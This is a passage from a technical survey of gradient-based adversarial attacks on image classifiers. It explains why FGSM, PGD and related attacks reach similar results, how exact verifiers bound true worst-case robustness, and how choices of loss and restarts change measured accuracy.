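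Momentum can break the invariance, because it adds gradients from different steps and h′(L) changes from step to step. For example, suppose a two-class network gives the true class a probability of 0.99 at the first step and 0.5 at the second. At one pixel, the gradient of the logit gap is 3 and then −1. If the loss is the logit gap, the gradients sum to 2 and the pixel moves up. Cross-entropy multiplies each gradient by 1 − p_y, so the sum becomes 0.03 − 0.5 = −0.47 and the pixel moves down. MI-FGSM divides each gradient by its ℓ1 norm, which cancels this factor, but raw gradient descent depends on it.

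### When every attack reaches the same corner

The invariance does not cover attacks with different starting points or step sizes. These still end at the same point if the loss is close to linear inside the ball, because the gradient then has the same signs everywhere and each pixel moves in one direction until it reaches its limit. The ℓ∞ ball is a high-dimensional cube, and the attack ends at its corner ε·sign(g), where g is the gradient.

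With the usual CIFAR-10 budget of 8/255 and a step size of 2/255, an attack that starts from the original image moves every pixel to its limit in four steps. An attack that starts from a random point may need eight, because a pixel can begin at the wrong end of its range, 16/255 from its limit. FGSM needs only one step. After eight steps, all three attacks have produced the same perturbation, and further steps would not change it because every pixel is already at its limit.

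A small example shows what happens when the loss curves. Measure the perturbations of two pixels in units of 1/255, so that the budget is 8, and let the gain in loss be

3δ₁ + 3δ₂ − ½δ₂².

At the original image the gradient is (3, 3), as it would be without the last term. But the gradient for the second pixel is 3 − δ₂, which turns negative once δ₂ passes 3, so the best perturbation is (8, 3).

| Attack | Steps | Final perturbation | Gain in loss |
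|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 1 | (8, 8) | 16.00 |
| BIM, step 2 | 10 | (8, 4) | 28.00 |
| PGD, step 2, started at (−5, −5.5) | 10 | (8, 2.5) | 28.38 |
| BIM, step 0.8 | 10 | (8, 3.2) | 28.48 |
| MI-FGSM, step 0.8, μ = 1 | 10 | (8, 4.8) | 26.88 |
| Best possible | | (8, 3) | 28.50 |

FGSM does badly because it moves the second pixel the full distance based on one gradient. The iterative attacks all come within 6% of the best gain and give the first pixel exactly the same value. Of these, MI-FGSM ends furthest from the peak because its running sum stays positive well after the gradient has changed sign, so the second pixel reaches 6.4 before turning back.

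With a step of 2, BIM moves the second pixel from 0 to 2 and then to 4. The gradient at 4 is negative, so the pixel returns to 2 and keeps alternating between the two values for the rest of the attack. A sign step has the same length however small the gradient is, so it doesn't shorten near the peak as a raw gradient step would. The two points lie one step apart on either side of the peak, so the better one is at most α/2 away from it. In this example, the loss at that point is at most α²/8 below the peak, and halving the step size cuts this bound to a quarter.

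### How linear real networks are

Qin, Martens and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Robustness through Local Linearization*, define a measure of how far the loss departs from a straight line inside the ball:

γ(ε, x) = max over ‖δ‖∞ ≤ ε of |L(x + δ) − L(x) − δᵀ∇L(x)|.

This number, γ, limits how much any attack can gain over FGSM. FGSM moves to the corner of the ball where the linear prediction of the loss is highest, and the actual loss there is at most γ below that prediction. At any other point in the ball, the prediction is no higher, and the actual loss exceeds it by at most γ. FGSM therefore comes within 2γ of the highest loss in the ball.

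Qin and colleagues estimated γ on the training images of CIFAR-10 networks with a budget of 8/255. It was around 10 when adversarial training used one or two PGD steps, and around 0.1 when it used four or more. A γ of 0.1 puts FGSM within about 0.2 of the maximum loss, while a γ of 10 allows almost any difference. The estimates come from a gradient search, so the true values may be higher.

Curvature has a visible effect on how far attacks disagree. Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and colleagues (2018), in *Robustness via curvature regularization, and vice versa*, took an ordinary CIFAR-10 network and trained it for 20 more epochs (passes through the data) on adversarial examples. The curvature of its loss fell sharply. These are the accuracies before and after, at a budget of 4/255:

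| Network | FGSM | DeepFool | PGD, 7 steps | PGD, 20 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 38.0% | 11.0% | 0.5% | 0.2% |
| After adversarial fine-tuning | 61.0% | 57.5% | 57.2% | 56.9% |

The gap between the weakest and the strongest attack shrank from 37.8 points to 4.1. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues call it somewhat paradoxical that the more robust network is also easier to attack well, since a simple method lowers its accuracy almost as much as a long search does. The two PGD runs also give similar results on the ordinary network, but only because both leave it with almost no correct answers.

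In *Measuring the False Sense of Security*, Gomes (2022) found that FGSM and PGD also produced more similar perturbations on a PGD-trained network than on ordinary ones. On CIFAR-10 at 8/255, the cosine of the angle between the two perturbations was 0.72 for a network trained with PGD at that budget and between 0.06 and 0.29 for three ordinary networks. If every pixel were at its limit, a cosine of 0.72 would mean that the two attacks push 86% of the pixels the same way. A cosine of 0.06 would mean 53%, close to the 50% expected by chance. Accuracy on the PGD-trained network was 35.0% under FGSM and 29.5% under PGD, while on one of the ordinary networks it was 43% under FGSM and 0% under PGD.

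Another test is to make the loss more linear and see whether the attacks' results get closer. Qin and colleagues did this by adding a penalty on γ to the training loss. With ordinary adversarial training, a CIFAR-10 network kept 56.76% accuracy under a 20-step sign attack and 48.79% under a much stronger attack that tried each wrong class in turn. With the penalty, the figures were 54.24% and 51.13%, so the gap fell from 8.0 points to 3.1. This is better evidence than a comparison of existing networks, though the penalty may have changed other properties of the network besides linearity.

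A network can lose its local linearity suddenly during training. Andriushchenko and Flammarion (2020), in *Understanding and Improving Fast Adversarial Training*, trained a CIFAR-10 network against FGSM and tracked its "gradient alignment", the cosine between the gradient at an image and the gradient at a random point in the ball around it. For about 22 epochs, the average loss under PGD was never more than 1.05 times the loss under FGSM. Then the alignment fell from 0.95 to 0.05 within a single epoch. Accuracy dropped from 40.1% to zero under PGD but rose from 43.5% to 86.7% under FGSM. In a much smaller network that failed in the same way, the cause was a single filter that had become an edge detector and amplified noise. Setting that filter to zero raised the alignment from 0.08 to 0.71.

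Andriushchenko and Flammarion also tested whether adversarial training works with only the corners of the ball. They used PGD but moved every pixel of each finished perturbation to one of its two limits. The network reached 50.64% robust accuracy, against 50.48% with ordinary PGD, a difference within the variation between runs. This is consistent with Yang and colleagues' finding that a large share of pixels end up on the boundary. FGSM also picks a corner, but training against it ended at zero robust accuracy, so further steps seem to help by finding a better corner.

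Adversarial training doesn't always align the gradients. Durgule (2026), in *Geometry Is Not Robustness*, attacked two adversarially trained Fashion-MNIST networks with a budget of 0.1 and compared the gradients at successive PGD steps. At the start of the attack, the average cosine similarity between these gradients was 0.758 for the network trained at a budget of 0.1 and only 0.198 for the one trained at 0.2. The average loss still levelled off within 20 steps on both. These are small networks on one dataset, but the results suggest that near-linearity cannot be the whole explanation.

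### What follows if only the logits are linear

The corner argument requires a linear loss. A weaker assumption is that the logits are linear in the pixels but the loss is a curved function of the logits. Under this assumption, repeated steps can still improve on a single step. *Adversarial Training is a Form of Data-dependent Operator Norm Regularization* analyses this case and finds that PGD becomes the power method, a classical matrix algorithm.

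If the logits are linear, a perturbation δ changes them by Jδ, where J is the network's Jacobian. Let the attacker maximise the Euclidean length of that change, ‖Jδ‖₂, under an ℓ2 budget. The gradient points along JᵀJδ. If the step is extremely long, the old perturbation no longer counts, and the projection leaves

δ_new = ε·JᵀJδ / ‖JᵀJδ‖₂.

The attack thus multiplies the perturbation by the same matrix at every step and rescales the result. The component along the direction that J stretches most grows fastest and soon dominates. Suppose J stretches one direction threefold and leaves lengths in a second, perpendicular direction unchanged. Each step then multiplies the first component by nine relative to the second. A perturbation whose second component starts ten times as large as its first changes the logits by 1.04ε at first, 2.14ε after one step and 2.98ε after two, approaching a limit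 of 3ε. Almost any starting point leads to this limit. A start on the opposite side leads to the opposite perturbation, which has exactly the same loss.

The exact result holds under strict conditions:

- The whole norm ball lies in a region where the network is linear. In a network built from ReLU units, which output zero for negative inputs and pass positive ones unchanged, this means that no unit switches on or off inside the ball.
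- The step size goes to infinity.
- The loss is the ℓ1, ℓ2 or ℓ∞ distance between the logits of the original and the perturbed image.
- The budget uses one of the same three norms.

Cross-entropy does not meet the third condition. Its gradient is also Jᵀ times a vector, but that vector is the difference between the predicted probabilities and the true label, so the iteration resembles the power method only in form.

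The result is also much less reassuring under ℓ∞ than under ℓ2. The step becomes ε·sign(JᵀJδ), and the attack can settle at more than one corner of the ℓ∞ ball. For example, with two pixels and JᵀJ with rows (1, −0.5) and (−0.5, 1), an attack that reaches either (ε, ε) or (ε, −ε) stays there, but the loss is ε at the first corner and 1.73ε at the second. Finding the best corner is NP-hard for this combination of norms, so no known method solves every large case efficiently. The power method therefore explains why the final loss of an ℓ2 attack doesn't depend on its starting point, but it can't explain why ℓ∞ attacks reach nearly the same loss.

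The paper's experiments on real networks give the idea some support. On CIFAR-10, perturbations from ten-step attacks lined up strongly with the directions that the Jacobian stretches most, and less with the others. An untrained network did not show this pattern. The hardened networks also stayed close to linear for perturbations up to the size used in training, even in the direction of the attack, whereas the ordinary network did not.

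### Many peaks of similar height

Attacks can also reach nearly the same loss without finding the same perturbation. To look for this, Mądry and colleagues started PGD from 100,000 uniformly random points in the ℓ∞ ball around each of five test images from MNIST and CIFAR-10, and continued each run until the loss stopped rising. They did this for ordinary and adversarially trained networks.

For each image and network, the final losses fell in a narrow range, with no extreme outliers. In plots of 20 runs from random starts, the losses rose along similar curves and levelled off after a few steps. The hardened networks ended at much lower losses than the ordinary ones.

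The perturbations that produced these losses were about as far apart as two random points in the ball, and the angles between pairs of them were close to 90 degrees. Along the straight line between two peaks, the loss dipped in the middle by a constant factor but stayed well above the loss at a random point. Some successful perturbations had a negative inner product with the gradient at the original image, so an attacker who followed only that gradient would have moved away from them.

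These angles are hard to reconcile with a nearly linear loss, because such a loss would send every run to the same corner. If two PGD perturbations each have a cosine of 0.72 with the FGSM perturbation, the angle between them would normally be well below 90 degrees. The digit experiments used a budget of 0.3, which is large enough to give gradients much more room to change. Mądry and colleagues also describe the angles for all their networks together. The runs probably reach corners that match in most coordinates on some hardened CIFAR-10 networks, and scatter on ordinary networks and on digits.

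It is less clear why the peaks should have similar heights. One possibility is that the loss adds up many small contributions, so random differences among them mostly average out. Imagine an image with 100 separate patches. In each patch, PGD has an even chance of settling on a pattern that adds 1.0 to the loss or on the opposite pattern, which adds 0.8. A run then adds about 90 to the loss, with a standard deviation of only 1. Two runs choose opposite patterns in about half the patches, which makes their perturbations roughly perpendicular. Nobody has shown that networks behave like this, but the example reproduces both main observations.

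The example also shows that such observations can't rule out much larger losses. The best possible gain in the example is 100, ten standard deviations above the average, and 100,000 restarts would almost certainly miss it. Mądry and colleagues acknowledge that isolated peaks with much larger losses may exist. They conjecture only that gradient-based attacks will not find much larger losses than PGD does.

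Attacks that reach similar losses may not fool a network on the same images. When the network is close to misclassifying an image, a slightly higher loss can be enough to cause the error. This is why restarts could noticeably lower the accuracy of Mądry's public digit network, even though they changed the loss very little in these experiments.

### Runs that repeat themselves

On hardened networks, many long PGD runs end up cycling through the same perturbations, like the second pixel in the example above. Without momentum or fresh randomness, each update depends only on the current perturbation, so a run that returns to one it has already visited will repeat the same steps forever and can't succeed later. *Stop Walking in Circles! Bailing Out Early in Projected Gradient Descent* uses this to end such runs early.

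The simplest cycle has two points. Suppose the nearest adversarial example lies just outside the ball, beyond one of its flat sides. The gradient pushes the perturbation towards it, and the projection returns the perturbation to the surface. Each step along the surface overshoots the best position, and the next step reverses it. The paper also found longer cycles. Those of length four or more were much more common on the CIFAR datasets than on ImageNet. It found no cycles in the interior of the ball.

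A run can repeat itself because a fixed step confines each pixel to a few values. If the run starts from the original image with α = ε/4, a pixel that stays clear of black and white can take only nine values. Across all the pixels, that still allows far too many combinations for a run to repeat by chance after 30 or 40 steps, so most of the pixels must have stopped moving. In one cycle of length two on a CIFAR-10 network, successive sign vectors had a cosine of about 0.7, which means that about 15% of the signs flipped at each step and the rest stayed the same. A pixel whose sign never changes can return to its old value only if it is stuck at its limit.

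To detect a cycle, the program hashes each perturbation into a short code and compares it with the codes from earlier steps. Identical perturbations always get the same code. The program stops when the network makes an error or a code repeats. This gives the same answer as a full run if the computer always produces the same gradient for the same input and no two different perturbations share a code.

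The paper tried this on 12 hardened networks with a limit of 1,000 steps and α = ε/4. Robust accuracy was identical to two decimal places with and without the check, for every network. The computation saved ranged from 1.7% to 96.4% of the steps. These are six of the networks, under the names they have on the RobustBench leaderboard:

| Network | Dataset | Robust accuracy, either way | Steps saved | Median steps on images that resisted |
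|---|---|---|---|---|
| ConvNeXt-L | ImageNet | 58.15% | 90.8% | 82 |
| ViT-B-ConvStem | ImageNet | 55.03% | 41.7% | 578 |
| WRN-70-16 | CIFAR-100 | 48.19% | 96.2% | 34 |
| Improving_edm | CIFAR-100 | 44.93% | 1.7% | 1,000 |
| Carmon2019 | CIFAR-10 | 62.01% | 45.8% | 442 |
| R18_ddpm | CIFAR-10 | 59.61% | 96.4% | 33 |

The step counts imply that the comparison runs also stopped at the first success, so the savings come only from detecting cycles. Running time mostly fell by a similar proportion, but it fell by only 35% for Carmon2019 and rose by 2% for Improving_edm, where the program kept checking for cycles that rarely occurred. It isn't clear why that network and a closely related one cycled so rarely within 1,000 steps.

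On each of the 12 networks, the median successful attack took two or three steps. With α = ε/4, a pixel needs four steps to reach its limit, so at least half of the successes came before the perturbation reached a corner. Variants that differ only after the first few steps will therefore fool most of the same images.

An attacker can use the saved steps to try new starting points. The paper tested this on seven CIFAR networks, jumping to a random point whenever a cycle appeared, with 500 steps in total per image. Compared with stopping at the cycle, this lowered robust accuracy by at most 0.34 points, and it did not lower it at all on two of the networks.

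## How close do the attacks come to the true worst case?

BIM, PGD and APGD work so similarly that all three can miss the same adversarial example, so their agreement doesn't show that none exists.

Zhou, Shen and colleagues (2024), in *SoundnessBench*, built networks on which attacks of this kind all miss the same adversarial examples. For each chosen input, they picked a random perturbation inside the ℓ∞ ball and trained the network to misclassify the resulting point. They also used adversarial training to make the network classify correctly the points that an attack found elsewhere in the ball. They kept the margin of the planted error small, because a larger margin made the point easier to find. After training, they discarded every planted example that a stronger attack could find, which left 206 hidden adversarial examples in 26 networks. Ordinary networks aren't trained this way, so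 the experiment doesn't show how often attacks miss adversarial examples in practice.

### The conjecture about gradient attacks

Mądry and colleagues conjecture that no attack using only gradients will find significantly better local maxima than PGD. They compare this to cryptography, where a system only has to resist attackers with a realistic amount of computation.

A gradient attack that regularly reached much higher losses than well-tuned PGD, using similar computation, would be evidence against the conjecture. A planted adversarial example doesn't refute it, and neither does a higher loss that a solver finds by other means. The comparison has to limit computation because PGD with unlimited random restarts would eventually start next to almost any adversarial example. The word "significantly" also leaves room for dispute. Later submissions gained 1.62 points over restarted PGD on Mądry's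 public digit network, which is a real improvement but too small to count as a refutation.

Whether PGD comes close to the true maximum is a separate question, and answering it takes a method that can rule out adversarial examples.

### How exact verification works

ReLU networks allow such a method because each unit is either on or off. Tjeng, Xiao and Tedrake (2017), in *Evaluating Robustness of Neural Networks with Mixed Integer Programming*, write each unit as a set of linear constraints with a switch. Let s be the unit's input and t = max(s, 0) its output, and suppose that s stays between l and u for every allowed perturbation, with l below zero and u above it. The switch a must be 0 or 1, and the constraints are

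t ≥ 0, t ≥ s, t ≤ u·a, t ≤ s − l·(1 − a).

If a is 0, the first and third constraints force t to be 0. If a is 1, the second and fourth force t to equal s. The rest of the network is linear, and so are the ℓ∞ budget and the pixel range. A solver can then look for a perturbation that raises a wrong class's logit above the true class's, or prove that none exists.

The solver first lets every switch take any value between 0 and 1. This gives a linear program, which is much easier to solve but allows outputs the real network can't produce. With l = −2 and u = 3, for example, a unit whose input is 0 could output as much as 1.2 if a is 0.4. If no wrong class can score highest even under these looser constraints, the network is robust at that image. Otherwise the solver splits the problem into two cases, one with a switch fixed at 0 and one with it fixed at 1, and keeps splitting until it finds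 a real adversarial example or has ruled out every case.

Each switch can double the number of cases, and the general problem is NP-complete. Units whose input cannot change sign inside the ball need no switch, so the running time depends heavily on how the network was trained. Tjeng and colleagues verified a digit network with 4,804 ReLU units, of which only about 121 per image had inputs that could change sign. Verification took 3.5 seconds per image on average, and more than 95% of images needed no splitting. A network with the same architecture, trained on PGD examples, had about 546 such units per image and took 136 seconds.

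A satisfiability solver can check whether any input within distance δ of the original receives a given wrong label. It returns either such an input or a proof that none exists. Repeating the check for different values of δ narrows down the smallest adversarial distance.

If the solver finishes on every image, it gives the exact worst-case accuracy. If it runs out of time on some, its proofs give only a lower bound and the adversarial examples it finds give only an upper bound. For one small digit network, PGD left 88.5% accuracy. The solver of Tjeng and colleagues found more adversarial examples, which lowered the upper bound to 85.6%, but it proved robustness for only 69.2% of the images, so the true worst-case accuracy is between 69.2% and 85.6%.

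### What the early exact answers showed

Carlini, Katz and colleagues (2017), in *Provably Minimally-Distorted Adversarial Examples*, compared the distances found by the Carlini–Wagner attack, adapted to the ℓ∞ and ℓ1 norms, with exact minimum distances. Their digit classifier had three layers, about 20,000 weights and fewer than 100 hidden units. They ran Reluplex, a satisfiability solver for ReLU networks, on ten images with nine wrong target classes each, for both an ordinary and an adversarially trained version of the network.

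Under ℓ∞, the solver finished 38 of the 90 searches on the ordinary network and 81 on the adversarially trained one. In the finished searches, exact search improved on the attack's distances by an average of 11.6% for both networks. Under ℓ1, the solver finished only 6 searches on the ordinary network and 64 on the adversarially trained one, where the average improvement was 6.3%.

An error of this size can affect the measured accuracy. If an attack's distances are 10% too long, at a budget of 0.20 it misses every image whose true distance lies between about 0.18 and 0.20. Some errors were much larger. For one image of a 9, the closest adversarial examples on the adversarially trained network were 21% to 47% closer than those the attack found, depending on the target class.

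The attack failed in these cases because its first steps led away from the closest adversarial example. When Carlini and colleagues moved the starting point slightly towards that example, gradient descent found it. Random steps before the descent did not help much. Carlini and colleagues read their results as support for Mądry's conjecture, but the exact solver is not a gradient attack, so the comparison mainly measures how much gradient attacks miss.

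Tjeng and colleagues measured the same thing for PGD itself, using fixed ℓ∞ budgets on whole test sets. The networks in the table come from certified training, which minimises a provable upper bound on the worst-case loss. The last column, calculated from their figures, leaves out images that the network misclassifies without perturbation.

| Dataset and budget | ReLU units | Error under PGD | True error | Share of vulnerable images that PGD missed |
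|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 0.1 | 4,804 | 4.11% | 4.38% | 11% |
| MNIST, 0.2 | 4,804 | 9.54% | 10.68% | 18% |
| MNIST, 0.3 | 4,804 | 22.70% | 25.79% | 21% |
| MNIST, 0.4 | 4,804 | 39.22% | 48.98% | 43% |
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | 6,244 | 48.23% | 49.84–50.20% | 15–18% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 107,496 | 76.52% | 77.29–77.60% | 18–23% |

The CIFAR-10 rows give ranges because the solver ran out of time on some images. For a small network with 400 ReLU units, trained on PGD examples, the error at a perturbation budget of 0.1 was 9.03% under PGD, while the true worst-case error was 9.74%. PGD therefore missed 12% of the vulnerable images.

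When PGD failed to find an adversarial example that existed, the closest one usually lay near the edge of the ball. Many starting points lead to an adversarial example if one lies well inside the ball, but few do if the only ones are in a sliver near its surface. The analysis used one random start per image, so restarts would probably have found some of the missed examples. Tjeng and colleagues also warn that a network could look robust to PGD if training pushed its adversarial examples towards the edge.

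### Exact answers in 2026

Verification software can now handle much larger networks. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) reports results for 13 tools. One of them, SuperSimple, is a deliberately simple baseline that runs PGD and then tries a quick proof, so its results show how many counterexamples ordinary PGD finds. α,β-CROWN came first, as it had the year before (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025, *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*).

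| Test set | Network parameters | Questions | Counterexamples found by PGD | Most found by any tool | Most proved safe by any tool | Left open |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentence classification | 4,000 | 1,080 | 662 | 662 | 418 | 0 |
| Aircraft collision avoidance | 13,000 | 186 | 38 | 47 | 139 | 0 |
| Malware classification | 0.1–1.5 million | 150 | 29 | 29 | 121 | 0 |
| CIFAR-100 | 2.5–3.8 million | 200 | 33 | 33 | 127 | 40 |
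| TinyImageNet | 3.6 million | 200 | 35 | 39 | 139 | 22 |
| SoundnessBench | 1.7 million | 60 | 0 | 45 | 14 | 1 |

On the sentence and malware classifiers, PGD found a counterexample in every case that has one, since the tools proved that the remaining cases have none. This is much better evidence that PGD reaches the worst case than agreement between attacks. The tie on CIFAR-100 is weaker evidence because forty cases are still open, and many verifiers run an attack before attempting a proof, so some of the 33 shared counterexamples may come from similar searches. The test set's organisers also deliberately kept a small share of images with adversarial examples. If they used an attack to identify those images, the selection favoured PGD.

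SoundnessBench, which follows the planted-example method of Zhou and colleagues, produced the opposite result. PGD found no counterexamples, while α,β-CROWN found 45. Another tool, whose methods include a PGD search, found 14, so better settings might have helped the PGD baseline a little.

A test set of small vision transformers is more informative about long PGD runs. Its designers removed every CIFAR-10 image on which PGD succeeded with 100 steps and 1,000 restarts at a budget of 1/255, along with images that were easy to prove robust. None of the competing tools found an adversarial example for any of the 200 images in the final set. α,β-CROWN proved 123 of them robust. Another tool, ACT, reported proofs for all 200, but this result calls for some caution because another verifier also reported proofs for every case in the 2023 competition. Zhou and colleagues note that the 2023 result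 was later found to be unsound because of problems with an external solver.

Zhou and colleagues found bugs in three well-known verifiers, including α,β-CROWN, so a claimed proof is only as reliable as the software that produced it. Proofs also usually assume exact arithmetic, while a real network rounds at every step, which can change the class of an image very close to the decision boundary.

### From small networks to large ones

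Certified training makes it possible to determine the true robust accuracy of some networks almost exactly at the usual CIFAR-10 budget of 8/255. Ladner and colleagues describe a seven-layer network for which α,β-CROWN proved 35.49% of the test images robust and reached its limit of 1,000 seconds per image on another 1.34%. The network's true robust accuracy is therefore between 35.49% and 36.83%. For a wider network at 2/255, the tool ran out of time on 14.33% of the images, so the true robust accuracy is only known to be between 60.28% and 74.61%.

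The most robust networks on the RobustBench leaderboard score far higher under attack, but those scores are only upper bounds on their true robust accuracy. The small-network results could make these bounds look tighter or looser than they are. Networks that are easy to verify have few units that switch inside the ball, so their loss is probably smoother and easier for PGD to climb than that of a typical large network. This would make PGD look better in exact comparisons than it is on large networks. But Tjeng and colleagues' PGD runs were modest by current standards, which would make PGD look worse.

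In the results of Tjeng and colleagues, the budget seems to matter more than the size of the network. For one digit-classification architecture, PGD missed 11% of the vulnerable images at a budget of 0.1 and 43% at 0.4, although a separate network was trained for each budget. The miss rate for the CIFAR-10 network, which had more than 20 times as many units, fell between these figures. One or two percentage points therefore seems a reasonable guess for the gap between a single PGD run at 8/255 and the true worst case on a large adversarially trained network, but nobody can currently check it by proof.

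### A thousand restarts

One test on a larger network suggests the gap can be wider. For *Using Pre-Training Can Improve Model Robustness and Uncertainty* (2019), Hendrycks, Lee and Mazeika adversarially trained a network on small ImageNet pictures and then briefly on CIFAR-10. With perturbations of up to 8/255, its accuracy was 57.4% under 20 PGD steps and 57.2% under 100. An outside researcher, Marius Mosbach, then ran 100 steps with 1,000 random restarts, which lowered the accuracy to 52.9%.

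Mosbach used only 1,000 of the 10,000 test images, so the two results are not directly comparable. Choosing a random subset of this size typically shifts the accuracy by about 1.5 points. The drop of 4.3 points is nearly three times as large, so the restarts probably caused most of it. On the full test set, they could plausibly lower accuracy by anywhere from about one to seven points. A single run on the same 1,000 images would have removed most of this uncertainty.

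This drop is compatible with the tightly clustered losses that Mądry and colleagues found from 100,000 starts, because a slightly higher loss is enough to cause an error on an image that is already close to one. Suppose that on some image the final logit gap varies between runs with a standard deviation of 0.1, and that the average run ends 0.3 short of an error. If the gaps follow a normal distribution, a single run succeeds about once in 740 attempts, while at least one of 1,000 restarts succeeds 74% of the time. If several percent of the test images are this close to an error, accuracy can fall by several points.

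The restart result counts against a stronger reading of the concentration finding, in which one long run would be enough to measure robustness. Five times as many steps lowered accuracy by only 0.2 points, which suggests that the runs had reached their peaks and that lowering accuracy further required new starting points. The result doesn't count against the conjecture, because the restarts also used PGD. It also doesn't overturn the main comparison by Hendrycks and colleagues, since their network still scored 7.1 points higher than one without the ImageNet training, which had been tested against a much weaker attack.

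### Attacks that use curvature

A second-order attack also uses curvature, the rate at which the gradient changes, to judge how far a step can go before the loss turns down. In a ReLU network, this adds less than one might expect. Where no unit switches on or off, the logits are linear in the pixels, and the matrix of second derivatives of the cross-entropy loss is

H = Jᵀ(diag(p) − ppᵀ)J,

where J is the Jacobian, p is the list of class probabilities, and diag(p) is a matrix with those probabilities on its diagonal. An attacker can calculate H from J and p without any second derivatives of the network. For the gap between two logits, H is zero. The bends that can mislead an attack come largely from units switching further along the path, and the curvature at the current point contains no information about those.

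L-BFGS, the optimiser that Szegedy and colleagues used in 2013, estimates curvature by comparing gradients at successive points, so it can adjust to curvature it has already encountered. L-BFGS needs only gradients, so if it consistently beat PGD by a large margin, that would be evidence against Mądry's conjecture.

The 2026 competition allows a rough comparison between PGD and SobolBox, a tool that treats the network as a black box. SobolBox spreads sample points over the allowed inputs, then refines the most promising ones with a swarm search and a version of L-BFGS. On the aircraft networks, which have five inputs, it found 42 of the 47 counterexamples, and PGD found 38. On the sentence classifiers, which have thirty inputs, it found 203 of 662, while PGD found them all. Because SobolBox combines several searches, its small lead on the aircraft networks may come from the wide sampling,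 which covers five dimensions far better than thirty, rather than from the curvature information L-BFGS uses.

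## Which changes make an attack stronger?

PGD fixes the form of each step, but the attacker still chooses the loss, the step size, the starting point and how to divide the computation between runs. On adversarially trained networks with usable gradients, a better step-size rule usually lowers the measured accuracy by a few tenths of a percentage point. Using two losses in one attack, or targeting each incorrect class in turn, lowers it by about one to three points.

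### The cross-entropy gradient

Written in terms of the logits, the cross-entropy loss is

L = −z_y + log Σ_k exp(z_k).

The gradient of the second term is the average of the logit gradients, weighted by the softmax probabilities, so ∇L = −∇z_y + Σ_k p_k∇z_k. The probabilities add up to 1, which lets us write −∇z_y as −Σ_k p_k∇z_y. The terms for the true class then cancel, which gives the weighted sum quoted in the second section:

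∇L = Σ_{j≠y} p_j(∇z_j − ∇z_y).

The margin loss uses only the leading wrong class:

M = max_{j≠y} z_j − z_y.

This is the logit gap from the Carlini–Wagner attack without the penalty on perturbation size, and it is positive exactly when the network misclassifies the input. With two classes, the sum has a single term and ∇L = (1 − p_y)∇M, so both losses give the same sign step.

With more than two classes, the signs of the two gradients can differ. Suppose that brightening a pixel raises the leading rival's logit by 1 relative to the true class's and lowers two other rivals' logits by 1 each on the same scale. If the three rivals have probabilities of 0.3, 0.2 and 0.2, the cross-entropy gradient at this pixel is 0.3 − 0.2 − 0.2 = −0.1, while the margin gradient is +1. The cross-entropy attack therefore darkens the pixel, while the margin attack brightens it.

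Rounding causes a further problem when the model is confident. In single precision, p_y rounds to exactly 1 once the true class's logit leads by about 17, and the −∇z_y part of the gradient disappears. At a lead of roughly 90 to 100, the other probabilities round to zero too, so the attack has no direction to follow.

*Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks* (Croce and Hein, 2020) reports results for a CIFAR-10 network that classifies 81.30% of unaltered images correctly. Every version of PGD tested with cross-entropy left its accuracy at 78.94%, while PGD with momentum and the margin loss reduced it to 40.21%. Dividing the logits by a constant before computing the cross-entropy also made the attack far more effective, so the main defect here was rounding in the cross-entropy computation.

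### A loss that ignores the scale of the logits

The margin loss still grows and shrinks with the logits, so an extreme rescaling could in principle make its gradient vanish as well. Croce and Hein therefore proposed the difference of logits ratio (DLR):

DLR = −(z_y − max_{j≠y} z_j) / (z_π1 − z_π3),

where z_π1 and z_π3 are the highest and third-highest logits. For the cat, whose logits are 2.1, 1.7 and 0.5, the DLR loss is −0.4/1.6 = −0.25. Multiplying every logit by ten, or adding five to each, leaves it at −0.25. It lies between −1 and 0 while the network is right and becomes positive when the network errs.

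The denominator also changes the direction of the attack. Call the second- and third-highest logits z₂ and z₃, and let r = (z_y − z₂)/(z_y − z₃). While the network is right, the DLR gradient points along

∇z₂ − (1 − r)∇z_y − r∇z₃.

When the input is close to being misclassified, r is near 0 and this is the margin gradient. When the two leading rivals are almost tied, r is near 1 and the true class's term nearly vanishes, so the attack mostly pushes the two rivals' logits apart. That helps single out one rival, but it uses steps that could have lowered the true class's logit.

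In Croce and Hein's tests, the margin loss was up to 21 points worse than DLR on a single network and never more than 5 points better. The largest gaps come from defences with misleading gradients. On sounder networks, the margin loss does better than DLR. In *Alternating Objectives Generates Stronger PGD-Based Adversarial Attacks*, Antoniou, Georgiou and Potamianos (2022) ran plain PGD with each loss on 25 published robust networks. The margin loss beat DLR on all 25, by 0.03 to 1.50 points. It beat cross-entropy on 22, tied on one and lost on two.

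### Using two losses in one run

Antoniou and colleagues also switched losses partway through a run. Every attack took 100 sign steps of length ε/4 from the original image, so only the loss varied. These are averages over their 15 CIFAR-10 networks, calculated from the individual results:

| Loss | Accuracy left |
|---|---|
| Cross-entropy | 58.47% |
| DLR | 57.40% |
| Margin | 56.95% |
| Margin, then DLR | 56.94% |
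| Margin, then cross-entropy | 56.20% |
| Separate 50-step runs with cross-entropy and margin, combined | 56.08% |
| Cross-entropy, then margin | 55.80% |
| Cross-entropy, then DLR | 55.76% |
| Cross-entropy, then margin, then DLR | 55.76% |

Starting with cross-entropy and finishing with the margin loss gains 1.15 points over the margin loss alone. Two independent runs of half the length, one with each loss, achieve about three-quarters of that gain without any switching. The two losses fool the network on partly different images, which is consistent with the overlap figures in *SDM*. Combining margin and DLR doesn't help because they are too similar, and adding a third loss gains almost nothing.

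Using cross-entropy first and the margin loss second gave a stronger attack than the reverse order on all 15 networks. A plausible reason is that cross-entropy includes all the wrong classes, which helps at the start, when it is unclear which one is within reach, while the margin loss depends mainly on the nearest one, which helps at the end. Adding the two losses in fixed proportions did not help, leaving 56.87% or 57.09% depending on the weights.

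Other refinements of the loss give nearly the same results. GAMA-PGD adds a term to the margin loss that rewards any change in the network's outputs and fades out during the run. The Margin Decomposition attack begins with only one of the margin loss's two logits, in case one has a much larger gradient that masks the other's. On the same 15 networks, they left average accuracies of 55.76% and 55.73%. When Antoniou and colleagues gave the three-loss attack the same shrinking step sizes as these two attacks, it left 55.63% and 55.61%. *Towards Million-Scale Adversarial Robustness Evaluation With Stronger Individual Attacks* (2024) builds on Margin Decomposition with a simpler loss and reports that the resulting attack beats the existing individual attacks.

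### One wrong class at a time

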